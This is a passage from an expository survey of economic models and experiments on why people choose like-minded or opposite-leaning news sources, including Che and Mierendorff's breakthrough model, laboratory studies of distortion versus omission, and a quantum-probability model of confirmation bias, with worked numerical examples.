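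Proposition 5 concerns a population of voters with identical costs, symmetric payoffs, and priors spread symmetrically around 0.5. Che and Mierendorff measure polarisation as the distance between the median belief of voters above 0.5 and that of voters below it. They prove the following for the case where the true state is L.

- Voters who start with own-biased outlets grow further apart over time. In the end each of them is at one of three beliefs: certainty that the state is L, or one of the two beliefs at which readers stop.
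- If the cost lies between the two cutoffs, the same widening happens in the electorate as a whole.
- Voters who start with opposite-biased outlets all learn the truth eventually.

The groups fare differently because their outlets can publish different breakthroughs. When L is true, the left-wing outlet has none to publish, since its breakthroughs would be for R. Its loyal readers drift left and stop reading, correct but without proof. The right-wing outlet can find proof of L. Some of its readers see that proof and immediately become certain they were wrong, while the rest drift right and stop reading before it arrives.

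Suppose priors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true state is L and the cost is 0.3. Without any news, the half of the population above 0.5 would choose wrongly. With news, the 15% who start above 0.85 still act at once and are wrong. Another 35% start between 0.5 and 0.85 and read the right-wing outlet. This group splits into 20% of the population who learn the truth and 15% who stop at 0.85 and choose wrongly. The share who choose wrongly therefore falls by two fifths, from 50% to 30%, but the electorate becomes more polarised as measured by the gap between the two medians, which widens from 0.50 to 0.70.

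With a cost of 0.1, the 86% of people who start with beliefs between 0.07 and 0.93 all learn the truth, and fewer than 7% of the population end up wrong. Yet the gap between the medians would still widen, from 0.50 to about 0.97. Nearly everybody is certain of the truth, so the median on that side is 0, and the measure compares that with the median of the few committed people left on the other side. The measure would therefore be a poor guide to whether the news was doing harm. Che and Mierendorff apply it to the electorate as a whole only when time is moderately costly.

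In this model, an echo chamber can make a partisan more confident only up to the belief at which she stops reading any source, 0.95 or 0.85 in these examples. People who are more certain than that were already so at the start, and they read nothing. The popular idea of an echo chamber has no such limit.

It is uncertain how well this describes real voters. Che and Mierendorff cite Martin and Yurukoglu's 2017 evidence that partisan news makes voters more polarised, which fits the partisans in their model. They also cite Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2011 finding that a significant number of people get news from outlets with different slants, which fits their moderates after a long spell without a breakthrough. But this second pattern has other explanations. Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious reader takes both papers to average out their slants, and someone may read two papers only because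 two front pages contain more information than one whole paper. A sharper test would follow individual moderates over time. The model predicts that they will begin with an outlet from the other side, grow less sure of their opinions, and only then start to read both.

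## What shifts the choice: a third option, costly errors, deadlines and noisy evidence

So far, readers have chosen between two actions, their mistakes have had a fixed size, and they could take as long as they thought worthwhile. Over time, their sources either found proof or found nothing. Most real decisions are more complicated, since voters can stay at home, job offers expire, and a damning document may be a forgery. Some of these complications strengthen the case for a like-minded source and others weaken it.

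### A third option

In their 2015 article on slant, Oliveros and Várdy examine what happens in their example of two newspapers when voters may abstain. A voter gains 1 if she votes for the better candidate, loses 2 if she votes for the worse one, and gets 0 if she abstains. The table shows what voters on the liberal side do. Conservatives do the reverse.

| Chance that the conservative is better | If everyone must vote | If voters may abstain |
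|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | Reads nothing, votes liberal | Reads nothing, votes liberal |
| 0.16 to 0.28 | Reads nothing, votes liberal | Reads the liberal paper, votes liberal or abstains |
| 0.28 to 0.33 | Follows the liberal paper | Reads the liberal paper, votes liberal or abstains |
| 0.33 to 0.47 | Follows the liberal paper | Reads the conservative paper, votes liberal or abstains |
| 0.47 to 0.50 | Follows the liberal paper | Follows the liberal paper |

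The fourth row breaks the pattern. Take a voter who gives the conservative a 0.4 chance of being better. If she had to vote, she would read the liberal paper. If she may abstain, she won't vote conservative even when the liberal paper endorses the conservative, because the endorsement raises her probability only to 0.63 and with these payoffs she needs more than two thirds. Whichever paper she reads, she will either vote liberal or stay at home, so the mistake she risks is voting liberal when the conservative is better. When the conservative is better, she would make this mistake 35% of the time with the liberal paper and 25% of the time with the conservative one. Her expected payoff is 0.19 with the conservative paper and 0.17 with the liberal one.

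These voters' subscriptions are an unreliable guide to their opinions, because some readers of the conservative paper are more liberal than some readers of the liberal one. Oliveros and Várdy add that a more polarised electorate may read more moderate news. In their general model, a centre-left outlet serves mild liberals, who follow its advice whatever it is, and stronger liberals, who follow it only when it agrees with them. They suggest this helps explain why centrist programmes such as PBS's *NewsHour* and ABC's *Good Morning America* have kept their ratings, though people also watch breakfast television for other reasons, such as the weather forecast.

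Part of the pattern arises only because voters have just two newspapers to choose from. Oliveros and Várdy say that the switch at 0.33 would disappear if voters could choose among newspapers of every slant, but the one at 0.47 would remain. The following example, which is not from any of the research papers, can show why. It uses the evidence scale of Suen's kind of adviser, who sees a score between 0 and 1 and recommends the job if the score is above his cutoff.

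Suppose the young company also offers a part-time contract, which would let the woman keep her present job. On a scale where a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the contract is worth 0.7 whether the company lasts or folds. She should now join full-time only if she is more than 70% sure that the company will last, and refuse outright only if she is less than 30% sure. If she plans to join after a recommendation and take the contract after a warning, her ideal adviser's cutoff is

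t = 0.7(1 − p) / [0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)]

where p is her prior for R.

| Prior for R | Best cutoff with two actions | Best cutoff with the contract | What she does after a warning | Payoff with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Refuses | 0.750 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.61 | Takes the contract | 0.770 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Takes the contract | 0.805 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.37 | Takes the contract | 0.852 |
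| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.21 | Takes the contract | 0.914 |

Someone with a prior of 0.6, who wanted an adviser who leans a little towards young companies, now wants one who leans against them. This is because she has to trust a recommendation enough to give up her job, while a warning only has to persuade her to take the contract. Leo, whose cutoff is 0.6, is almost perfect for her. The woman with a prior of 0.8 still wants an adviser who leans her way, but less strongly than Ralph does.

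The best cutoff jumps from 0.48 to 0.68 when the prior passes 0.525, because the reader starts to respond to a warning by taking the contract instead of refusing. This jump corresponds to the lasting switch in the newspaper example. The cutoff then falls smoothly and reaches 0.5 at a prior of 0.7. So the only readers who want a source from the other side are those with priors between 0.525 and 0.7 and the corresponding readers who expect the company to fold.

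The safe action matters only if it is valuable enough. For the woman with a prior of 0.8, a contract worth less than about 0.64 would change nothing, and Ralph would still be her best adviser. If the contract is worth more than that, she loses something by hearing only "take it" or "stay" instead of the adviser's score. The right adviser's verdict was as good to her as his score when she had two actions, but with three, a reader with a prior of 0.6 would get 0.797 from the score and 0.770 from the best verdict.

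Che and Mierendorff add a middle action to their model of breakthroughs and find a new plan, the *m-strategy*. A reader with a middling belief takes the middle action at once. A reader who is somewhat surer of R follows the source that leans towards L, hoping for proof of R. If none arrives, her belief in R falls until she takes the middle action.

Suppose, using our own figures, that a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, that an adviser takes a month on average to find proof if there is any to find, and that each month of waiting lowers the payoff by 0.25. Without a middle action, everyone who consults an adviser chooses the like-minded one. Now add a contract worth 0.6, which is what a full-time decision is worth to someone 80% sure of it. Readers with priors between 0.375 and 0.625 take the contract immediately. Readers between 0.625 and about 0.78 follow Pia, who reports proof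 only when it favours the company, and take the contract if she has found none by the time their belief has dropped to 0.625. Only readers between about 0.78 and 0.875 still follow Omar, the like-minded adviser, and those above 0.875 join at once. At a prior of 0.75, following Pia is worth 0.613, only slightly more than taking the contract immediately (0.600) or following Omar (0.591).

In both kinds of model, a safe option therefore makes the other side's sources more attractive, mostly to people who lean only mildly. Che and Mierendorff derive the endpoints of the middle range in their online appendix and say that any finite number of further actions can be added in the same way.

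### Costlier mistakes

Che and Mierendorff prove three propositions about what happens when the payoffs or the cost of time change. Proposition 2 shows that if mistakes become more costly, people with stronger opinions start reading, and in the limit everybody does. Raising the reward for one correct decision mainly leads people who doubt that decision to start reading. Suppose a month of reading costs 0.3, and joining a sound company is worth 3 instead of 1. The prior below which pessimists refuse without reading then falls from 0.15 to 0.075, because they would gain more from joining if the company turned out to be sound.

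By Proposition 3, once both mistakes are costly enough, some readers begin to hold out for proof by following the source that leans against them, and the range of beliefs at which they do so keeps growing as mistakes get worse. Take the woman with a prior of 0.8. At a cost of 0.3 a month she did best with Omar, who was worth 0.616 to her against Pia's 0.497. If a wrong decision costs her 3 instead of 1, she will listen to Omar for up to five weeks before taking the job and still be wrong 6.5% of the time, so his value drops to 0.430. Pia's value remains 0.497 because a reader who waits for proof never makes a mistake, so the woman should switch to Pia.

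When no mistake is acceptable, everyone uses opposite-biased learning. Che and Mierendorff compare people in this position to a scientist who thinks that only a proof or a disproof can advance her subject.

It matters whether both mistakes become worse or only one. Suppose that joining a doomed company means a loss of 3, while missing a sound one still means a loss of only 1. The woman's action threshold is now 0.67, so without advice she would still take the job. But she should listen to Pia rather than Omar. If Pia finds no proof that the company is sound, the woman should keep listening until her belief that it is sound has fallen to 0.15, and then stay put. Listening to Pia takes 1.4 months on average and is worth 0.513, compared with 0.430 for listening to Omar. Omar is worth less because she would take the job unless he found evidence against the company, and wrongly taking the job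 is now the worse mistake.

In the model, a *dividing belief* separates people who follow the L-leaning source until they are sure enough to choose l from people who follow the R-leaning source until they are sure enough to choose r. It is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.88 in this example. The woman's belief is on Pia's side of 0.88, so Che and Mierendorff would still call her plan own-biased learning, even though Pia leans away from the state the woman thinks likelier. When the stakes are unequal, the choice of source therefore depends on which action she would be content to fall back on if she heard nothing, as well as on which state she believes in.

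Impatience has a less obvious effect. One would expect a reader who discounts the future more heavily to read less, and Proposition 4 shows that this is true only if mistakes aren't too painful. The highest cost per month at which anybody reads shows the difference. Let a right decision be worth 1, let λ, the rate at which proof arrives, be 1 a month, and call the discount rate ρ. From the formula in the online appendix, the highest cost is

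- (1 − ρ)/2 if a wrong decision is worth 0,
- 1, whatever ρ is, if a wrong decision is worth −1,
- 2 + ρ if a wrong decision is worth −3.

In the last case, an undecided person who acted at once would expect a loss of 1. Discounting makes a later loss seem smaller, so the more she discounts the future, the more she prefers to delay the decision, and she may as well read while she waits. Similarly, the lower cutoff, below which some readers wait for proof, falls with ρ when the gain from being right exceeds the loss from being wrong, and rises with ρ when the loss from being wrong is large enough.

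### Deadlines

A deadline on a job offer favours a like-minded source. Suppose the woman has a prior of 0.8, and she loses 0.1 for each month she waits and, as before, 1 for either kind of mistake. With unlimited time, Pia is her best adviser. But if the offer lapses after a month, Pia's silence over that month lowers her belief only to 0.60. She would take the job whether or not Pia found proof, so consulting Pia doesn't help her. A month with Omar is worth 0.760, compared with 0.6 for accepting immediately.

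If the offer stays open for three months, she does slightly better by starting with Pia. After six weeks without proof, her belief has fallen to 0.5, and she should then pick one adviser and stay with that choice until the deadline. This plan is worth 0.784, compared with 0.775 from following Omar. Unlike the reader with unlimited time, she doesn't divide her attention at 0.5, because she can't count on proof arriving before she has to choose.

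Che and Mierendorff prove nothing about deadlines in continuous time, but they conjecture that readers shift towards their own side as a deadline approaches. They base this on their two-period example, in which the last report always comes from the like-minded source. They expect their other results to hold if the deadline is far enough away. As evidence for the shift, they cite Stroud's 2008 analysis of a large 2004 survey of American voters, which found that partisan news consumption intensified as the election approached. The same pattern could arise because campaigns work hard in the final weeks to make people feel like partisans, or because readers' taste for agreement grows.

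### When one side is easier to prove

So far, Omar and Pia have been equally quick to find proof when it existed. In real questions, proof is often easier to find for one side than the other. A sound company can publish a large signed contract to show that it is sound, while a troubled company can hide its problems for months.

Suppose Pia still needs a month on average to prove that a sound company is sound, but Omar needs five months to expose a failing one. A month of listening costs 0.3, a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. For a reader who starts with a 0.7 belief that the company is sound, a month with Omar is worth at most 0.3 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.12, which is less than it costs. Pia is worth listening to because she would prove a sound company sound quickly, so the absence of proof is a bad sign. The reader should follow Pia until she proves the company sound or the reader's belief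 that it is sound falls to 0.15. This plan is worth 0.468, against 0.4 from accepting immediately.

In this example, nobody who thinks the company will probably last follows the like-minded adviser. Those with priors between 0.5 and about 0.74 follow Pia, and those above 0.74 take the job at once. People who think the company will probably fold still follow the like-minded adviser, Pia, who leans towards L. So like-minded sources can be the better choice for people on only one side of a question.

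Che and Mierendorff find the same pattern in a numerical example where proof of L arrives at 0.6 times the rate of proof of R. At a moderate cost, their reader never looks for proof of L. At a low cost, some readers do hold out for proof, but the belief at which they divide their attention falls below one half. With equal payoffs and no discounting, the formula in the online appendix gives 0.375 for this belief, and a reader who holds it would spend 62.5% of her time on the slower source. If the two rates differ only a little, the original pattern of immediate action, own-biased learning and opposite-biased learning remains. The appendix outlines how the main steps of the proof change but does not restate the whole theorem.

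### Finding what one was not looking for

In the basic model, a reader who gives Omar all her attention can never find proof that the company is sound. But a prosecutor looking for evidence of guilt may happen to find an alibi. To allow for this, Che and Mierendorff limit how much attention can go to one source, so that some always goes to the other.

The limit hurts the reader who holds out for proof less than the reader on the like-minded plan. The reader who holds out for proof wants to concentrate on one source for a while, but she eventually divides her attention equally, which the limit doesn't prevent. If nobody can give one source more than 80% of her attention, the highest cost at which some readers hold out for proof rises from 0.24 to 0.28 in the example with payoffs of 1 and −1. The highest cost at which anybody reads falls from 1 to 0.8. So accidental discoveries tilt the choice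 slightly towards the other side's source, but only for undecided readers whose cost is close to the cutoff. According to the online appendix, which gives the new cutoffs, the proofs need only minor changes, so this result is nearly as well supported as the original theorem.

### Two front pages

A reader often learns more from an hour with a second newspaper than from a second hour with the first. The basic model doesn't capture this, because halving the attention given to a source always halves the rate at which it produces proof. Che and Mierendorff therefore replace the share of attention α with g(α), a function that rises quickly at first and then flattens. In their numerical example, half of a reader's attention produces proof at 66% of the full rate, so a completely undecided reader who split her time equally would wait about 1.5 months for proof instead of 2.

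Readers then mix sources at many beliefs, not only at the one where hearing nothing from one source offsets hearing nothing from the other. If a reader's mix favors like-minded sources, it shifts further toward them as she grows surer. For example, a right-leaning voter who hears no breakthrough reads more and more right-wing news. Che and Mierendorff note that this strengthens the echo chamber, because her mix of news changes along with her opinion. Readers who hold out for proof instead read a more balanced mix as they become less sure.

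The result for people on the verge of a decision is almost unchanged. In the appendix, readers stop at exactly the same beliefs as in the basic model. As a reader approaches the belief at which she will stop, her loss from reading only her own side shrinks to zero, even though a little time with the other side would be very productive, because any proof it gave her would only confirm the action she is about to take. Unlike the extensions above, this one has a complete theorem, though it covers only the case where the two right actions are worth the same and the two mistakes are equally bad.

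### Breakthroughs that turn out to be wrong

So far, a breakthrough has meant proof. Suppose instead that Pia occasionally finds convincing evidence that a failing company is sound, at a fiftieth of the rate for a sound one. Her news then multiplies the woman's odds on R by 50. If it comes on the first day, the odds rise from 4:1 to 200:1. If it comes after a month of silence, the odds have fallen to 1.5:1, and the same news raises them only to 75:1. The woman acts on the news in either case, but she is more than twice as likely to be wrong if it came after the month of silence.

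In a 2017 version of their paper, Che and Mierendorff derive the result that slower decisions are less accurate among people who start with the same prior. Psychologists often find this pattern in experiments on perception and consumer choice. When priors differ, an undecided reader still waits longer than a confident one and is right more often.

False breakthroughs don't change the choice between sources if they are rare enough that one report is sufficient for a decision. Che and Mierendorff solved one case where one report isn't enough. In that case, a reader may keep reading after a breakthrough, and her belief can jump several times between the ranges where she prefers each source. They don't offer a general rule for such cases, which probably include most political news.

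Che and Mierendorff prove in Proposition 6 that, within a particular class of sources, frequent weak evidence is never better for a reader than rare proof, as long as she chooses the right one of the two sources that offer proof. In each short period of length dt, a source in this class reports L with probability a when the state is L and reports R with probability b when the state is R, and a + b can't exceed 1 + λdt. A source at this limit can be more accurate in one state only by being less accurate in the other. Suppose the woman at 0.8 wanted news that merely lowered her belief to 0.3, instead of proof that the company would fold. She would hear it 1.12 times a month on average from a failing company instead of once, but she would also hear it 0.12 times a month from a sound one. Because she thinks sound companies are four times as common, the more frequent news doesn't make up for the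 false alarms.

With Suen's advisers, every score on the evidence scale is informative, so a reader who leans mildly wants an adviser who does too. In Che and Mierendorff's class of sources, scores in the middle carry no information and only those at the two ends are conclusive. A moderate newspaper therefore never attracts readers in their model, even if it is sold alongside partisan ones. Real newspapers probably fall somewhere in between, which makes the prediction that everyone chooses an extreme source one of the less plausible parts of the model.

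### Other models of reading over time

Che and Mierendorff's model has only two states, so doubting one means believing more in the other. Nikandrova and Pancs (2018), in *Dynamic project selection*, study a company that must choose between its two divisions' projects, whose values are unknown at first. Each division can investigate its own project at a cost, and can stop and resume at any time. According to Che and Mierendorff, news arrives in breakthroughs in this model too, but learning about one project reveals nothing about the other.

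A "like-minded source" is then hard to define. A manager who favours project A could change her mind if A turned out to be bad or if B turned out to be excellent, so investigating either project could surprise her. The advice to look for news that would change one's decision still makes sense just before a choice, but it no longer picks out one source. Nikandrova and Pancs work out which project to investigate, and when, to maximise the company's expected cash flow, not which way an investigator should lean.

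Mayskaya's model, first circulated in 2016, belongs to the same family. Che and Mierendorff cite it and Nikandrova and Pancs's model as examples of limited progress on problems with more than two states but only two news sources. With n states there could be n sources of good news and n of bad news, and they conjecture that a general solution would be unmanageable. The own-biased result is therefore about yes-or-no questions, and nobody in this group of papers claims to have extended it to questions with many possible answers.

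Zhong's model lets the reader choose almost any kind of evidence, including evidence that accumulates gradually. Che and Mierendorff report that Zhong finds breakthroughs to be the best kind, which supports their assumption about how news arrives. But the breakthroughs in Zhong's model need not be conclusive, and the cost of a report depends on the reader's beliefs, as in rational inattention models, so Che and Mierendorff say that neither model can be derived from the other. Zhong's result therefore doesn't settle whether a like-minded source is best for a reader whose newspaper costs the same whatever she believes.

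The preference for like-minded sources disappears in *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2022). The decision-maker wants to know a weighted sum of several unknowns, such as the number of people infected with a disease across several cities. Each source reports on one unknown, with noise that averages out as she spends more time on that source. The unknowns are normally distributed and may be correlated.

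Under certain conditions on her prior, the reader should start with the most informative source and add the others at dates she could fix in advance. In an invented example, a company's profit is the sum of its home and foreign sales. The variance of the reader's belief is 4 for home sales and 1 for foreign sales, and a month spent studying either gives her a figure whose noise has a variance of 1. She should study only home sales for three weeks, until she is equally unsure of both, and then divide her time equally. This schedule doesn't depend on whether she expects a profit or a loss, what she has heard so far, or what decision she has to make.

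Her plan is this simple because each source gives her a noisy number rather than a verdict. The number reduces her uncertainty by the same amount whatever its value, so, unlike with Omar or Ralph, there is no unexpected report worth waiting for. Liang and colleagues stress that the plan can be this robust only when the best uses of her time for different stopping dates don't conflict. When they do conflict, the best plan generally depends on her decision and on when she expects to stop.

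Slanted sources can still do harm in this setting. In one application, a liberal and a conservative outlet report on the same unknown, such as the cost of a policy, and compete for readers' time. Each chooses how biased and how noisy to make its reports. Liang and colleagues find that when outlets have a reason to be biased, they move further apart and produce noisier news. Even a reader who corrects perfectly for the slant would then be worse informed.

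## 2018 to 2026: sources that distort and sources that leave out

Omar favours young companies by sometimes saying "take it" when he should say "stay". An editor can be just as biased without printing anything false, by running the stories that suit her and dropping the others. Charness and colleagues call the first habit bias by commission and the second bias by omission, or more plainly *distortion* and *omission*. They show that a reader does best with the source that leans her way when sources distort, and with the one that leans the other way when sources omit.

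### Two ways to lean

An example with invented figures shows why. The woman with the job offer now gives the company a 0.7 chance of lasting. She will still take the job if she thinks the company is more likely than not to last. Omar and Pia distort as before, at the rates in the table below.

Rosa and Luke write newsletters about young companies, and they print only documents that prove whether a company is sound or failing. Rosa likes young companies. She prints the proof 80% of the time when a company is sound and 60% of the time when it is failing. Luke distrusts young companies, and he prints the proof 60% of the time when a company is sound and 80% of the time when it is failing. When either prints nothing, the reader can't tell whether there was nothing to print.

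| Source | If the company will last | If the company will fold | Right decisions at a prior of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar (distorts, own-biased) | always "take it" | "stay" 40%, "take it" 60% | 0.82 |
| Pia (distorts, opposite-biased) | "take it" 40%, "stay" 60% | always "stay" | 0.70 |
| Rosa (omits, own-biased) | proof 80%, silence 20% | proof 60%, silence 40% | 0.88 |
| Luke (omits, opposite-biased) | proof 60%, silence 40% | proof 80%, silence 20% | 0.94 |

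When Pia warns the woman about the company, the woman still puts it at 0.58 and takes the job, so Pia's advice adds nothing to the 0.70 she gets without advice. Omar's warnings save her from 12 bad moves in 100.

Rosa and Luke never say anything untrue, so the reader can go wrong only when they are silent. The probability that the company is sound is 0.54 if Rosa is silent and 0.82 if Luke is silent, so the reader takes the job in both cases. She regrets it if the company was failing, which happens with 40% of failing companies if she reads Rosa and 20% if she reads Luke.

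Charness and colleagues prove both results for pairs of sources that are mirror images. They add that the reader doesn't need Bayes' rule to choose well. A reader who thought silence meant nothing would still pick Luke, because she would take the job after silence from either writer, and Luke is silent about fewer failing companies.

Both results follow from the same rule, that the woman should choose the source most likely to give her the report that would rightly change her action. For her, that report is a true warning that she has reason to believe. Pia warns against every failing company, but also against so many sound ones that the woman has little reason to believe her. Omar gives a believable warning for 40% of failing companies, Rosa for 60% and Luke for 80%.

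The words "like-minded" and "opposite" can mislead. Suppose Luke stopped printing good news and printed proof against only 40% of failing companies. He would then tell the woman the same things as Omar, except that he would be silent whenever Omar says "take it", so she would learn the same from either man. Yet Omar counts as her ally and Luke as a critic. Advice to read one's own side, or the other side, therefore means little until one knows what each side does with evidence against itself.

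The choice also depends on whether she can trust a critic's bad news. Suppose Luke sometimes falls for a forgery and prints convincing but false evidence against a sound company. If this happens to more than about one sound company in twelve, Rosa becomes the better choice. For a reader with a prior of 0.9 that the company is sound, the limit is about one in 45. The surer the reader is, the more a hostile source's false alarms harm her relative to how much its correct warnings help her.

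### What people chose in the laboratory

Charness and colleagues tested whether people make these choices well. The figures below come from their August 2018 draft, which covers 344 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each of 14 rounds, a computer drew a ball from an urn of 20 orange and green balls, and participants guessed its colour. They earned $10 if their guess was right in a single, randomly chosen round. They knew the mix of balls, which gave them a prior of 0.7, 0.75 or 0.8 for one colour or the other.

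Before guessing, each participant chose between two computerised advisers, knowing exactly how often each would give each possible report. The advisers distorted information in six rounds and left it out in six others. The last two rounds were the control described earlier, in which one adviser was better for everybody. The experimenters gave no feedback between rounds and used coloured balls so that taste and trust could not affect the choices.

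People chose correctly 89% of the time in the control rounds, so they had understood the task. They chose correctly 64% of the time when the advisers distorted information and 52% of the time, about chance, when the advisers omitted it.

Few participants chose at random, however. Charness and colleagues considered four rules that people might be following, and 70% of participants made at least ten of their twelve choices in line with one of them. Only about 8% of simulated participants who chose at random did so.

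| Rule | When advisers distort | When advisers omit | Share of matched participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | own-biased | opposite-biased | 35% |
| Confirmation-seeking | own-biased | own-biased | 35% |
| Contradiction-seeking | opposite-biased | opposite-biased | 17% |
| Certainty-seeking | opposite-biased | own-biased | 13% |

Confirmation-seekers thus made up about a quarter of all participants, as many as the people who chose well. The version Charness and colleagues published in 2021 also reports strong evidence of confirmation-seeking, with less contradiction-seeking. The table also shows why people did better with distorting advisers. Confirmation-seekers choose correctly in those rounds, though for no good reason, and choose wrongly in all the others. If the experiment had included only distortion, they would have looked like Calvert's rational reader.

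Choosing the worse adviser made participants' guesses much less accurate. At a prior of 0.7, a perfect reasoner would add 21 correct guesses per 100 with the better adviser and 9 with the worse one, whichever kind of bias the advisers had. Participants improved on their prior about seven times as much when they had chosen the better adviser, partly because they made poorer use of the worse one. In some rounds with a prior of 0.8, people who had chosen the worse adviser guessed less accurately than they would have by ignoring it.

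The experimenters tested whether people avoided the better adviser because they knew they would misread it. They gave 158 of the participants a second set of rounds in which they had to use each adviser in turn, and everyone did better with the better advisers. Charness and colleagues estimate that confirmation-seekers, who had achieved 41% of the possible improvement, would have achieved 77% if they had chosen the better adviser and guessed as they did in these rounds.

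Participants' beliefs also did little to explain their choices. An adviser's value, calculated from what a participant said he would believe after each report, barely predicted whether he chose that adviser. In the survey afterwards, many described their rule accurately and recommended it to others, sometimes with thoughtful but mistaken arguments about probability. People who did worse on a paid reasoning test were more likely to follow a mistaken rule. So a good deal of selective exposure may come from people matching a source's lean to their own because it seems natural, rather than from self-defence or good sense.

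### When one adviser is more reliable

Charness and colleagues used advisers who were equally good apart from their lean. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem* (Latin for "hear the other side"), let the quality differ as well. Their advisers distort as Omar and Pia do. Let q be the share of failing companies that Omar wrongly recommends, and w the share of sound companies that Pia wrongly warns against. A reader with a prior p above 0.5 should then choose Pia only if

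w < q × (1 − p)/p

The reader weights each error rate by how likely they think the state in which that error occurs is. At a prior of 0.6, Pia's error rate must therefore be less than two thirds of Omar's, and at 0.8 it must be less than a quarter.

Montanari and Nunnari ran the test online in 2017 with 201 Americans, again with coloured balls. When both experts erred 50% of the time in the state that went against their bias, the own-biased expert was the better choice. Participants chose that expert in 66% of decisions at a prior of 0.6 and in 70% at a prior of 0.8. In two other groups, the own-biased expert erred 70% of the time and the opposite-biased one 30%.

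| Prior | Accuracy with the own-biased expert | Accuracy with the opposite-biased expert | Share of decisions for the own-biased expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 24% |

The two accuracy columns follow from the error rates. At a prior of 0.8, no report from the more reliable expert should change the guess, yet participants chose that expert in three quarters of decisions. They seem to have followed the rule "listen to the more reliable source", which is sensible for someone who is undecided, and ignored how strong their prior was.

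The Americans in this online experiment mostly saw their mistakes run against their own side, while the Santa Barbara participants studied by Charness and colleagues made mistakes that ran mostly towards it. A general wish to hear agreement can't easily explain both patterns. A habit of choosing by whatever feature stands out could, since the Santa Barbara participants saw advisers who differed only in lean, while the Americans saw one adviser who was plainly more accurate.

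Montanari and Nunnari also found that participants often failed to act when the own-biased expert reported against its own side, even though such a report is conclusive in this design. This is a problem for Calvert's argument, because Omar is useful only if the woman acts on his rare warnings. If she ignored half of them, he would help her make 6 extra right decisions in 100 instead of 12.

Something similar may happen with real news. In a survey experiment on the pandemic, *Biases in Information Selection and Processing* (2024), people chose between optimistic and pessimistic headlines and then read a randomly assigned article. Those with more pessimistic prior beliefs tended to prefer more pessimistic headlines, and people who got the article they hadn't chosen discounted it.

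People can be much better at seeking variety when the task makes its value easy to see. In *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2022), participants estimated the average of seven random numbers between 1 and 100. They could pay to see three of the numbers and choose how many of the three would be high (above 50) and how many low. When every combination cost the same, about 95% bought a mix of high and low. Fewer did when a mix cost more, but 20% still bought one at the largest price difference.

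Participants also learned how many of the other four numbers were high. Any three numbers would therefore reduce a perfect statistician's uncertainty equally, and she would gain nothing from a mix. A mix does help someone who simply averages the numbers she sees, and the participants who were worst at combining numbers were the most likely to buy one. Like Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers, these sources report numbers, so hearing both sides cancels their slants. This result gives no reason to think that the same people would do well with sources that report verdicts.

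### A decision that affects other people

In all these experiments, a participant who chose badly hurt only herself. *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions* (Innocenti and Rohde, 2025) studied a choice that affects a group. Its participants came from the German Internet Panel, a long-running online survey of a random sample of the population, and played once in groups of four. Each had 10 units of money to keep or put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot paid each of the four members a fixed return of less than one unit, so a purely selfish player would keep everything. The group gains from contributions if the return is above a quarter of a unit.

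Participants didn't know whether the return was high or low, and the experimenters varied the prior they were given. One group decided using only the prior. The others could first get one free report from one of two sources. The "low-biased" source usually reports a low return but sometimes proves that it is high, and the "high-biased" source does the reverse. The experimenters calculated the correct posterior for each participant, so nobody had to use Bayes' rule.

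Of those offered a report, 87% took one, and 65% of the takers chose the low-biased source. The prior made no significant difference, although Che and Mierendorff's model suggests it should. Average contributions were lower than in the group that had no reports, and more people contributed nothing. Whether the group's total earnings were also lower depended on the size of the returns and how one measures efficiency.

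Innocenti and Rohde explain which source people chose by what they wanted to do with their money. Participants who cared about the group preferred to contribute and looked for proof that contributing would do good, which only the low-biased source could supply. Selfish participants took fewer reports, and those who took one were more likely to choose the high-biased source, which could prove that contributing was pointless. People who said they were willing to pay for environmental protection also avoided the high-biased source. On this account, people wanted a report that would justify what they already preferred to do rather than change it.

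The majority's choice fits the decision models in another way. Someone who will give up money only if she is nearly certain that it helps will keep it by default, and only proof of a high return would rightly change her action. She should therefore choose the low-biased source over a wide range of priors. The results don't clearly distinguish her from someone who seeks a justification.

Innocenti and Rohde attribute part of the fall in contributions to a fall in the average belief, which they say happened because the low-biased source was popular. A source's bias can't lower the average belief by itself, because correct posteriors average out to the prior unless the return turns out low more often than the prior implied. But the low-biased source makes most of its readers slightly more pessimistic and a few certain of a high return. That alone could reduce contributions, if the pessimistic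 readers cut back by more in total than the others add.

### A quantum model of like-minded reading

In June 2026, Brody, Friston and colleagues used the mathematics of quantum theory to give a new derivation of the case for like-minded sources. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* considers someone who must decide which of two hypotheses is true, such as whether or not energy prices will rise, and who can choose a newspaper first. She wants to minimize the probability of a wrong decision.

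They give each hypothesis and each newspaper a position, which is an angle. If hypothesis k sits at angle θₖ and it is true, a newspaper at angle θ will report "yes" with probability

bₖ(θ) = cos²((θ − θₖ)/2)

If her prior for hypothesis 2 is p, and she follows the newspaper's report, she will be wrong with probability

p(1 − b₂) + (1 − p)b₁

The first term is the chance that hypothesis 2 is true and the newspaper denies it. The second is the chance that hypothesis 1 is true and the newspaper affirms hypothesis 2. The best angle is neutral when p is 0.5 and moves steadily towards hypothesis 2 as p rises.

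In the main example, the two hypotheses are 45 degrees apart. At a prior of 0.7, the formulas imply that the best newspaper affirms the likelier hypothesis 96% of the time when it is true and 68% when it is false. These figures are close to Ralph's, which were 96% and 64%. Reading this newspaper cuts the reader's chance of error from 30% to 23%. A neutral newspaper, right 69% of the time under either hypothesis, would be useless to her.

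The quantum part of the model is an assumption about how the newspapers relate to one another. In ordinary probability, one can always tabulate the probability of each combination of reports from two newspapers. Brody and colleagues assume that no such table exists for newspapers at different angles, and that the order in which a reader reads them can change her belief. They say that a person may be unable to weigh two questions at once because thinking about one changes how she understands the other. They don't claim that the brain is a quantum device.

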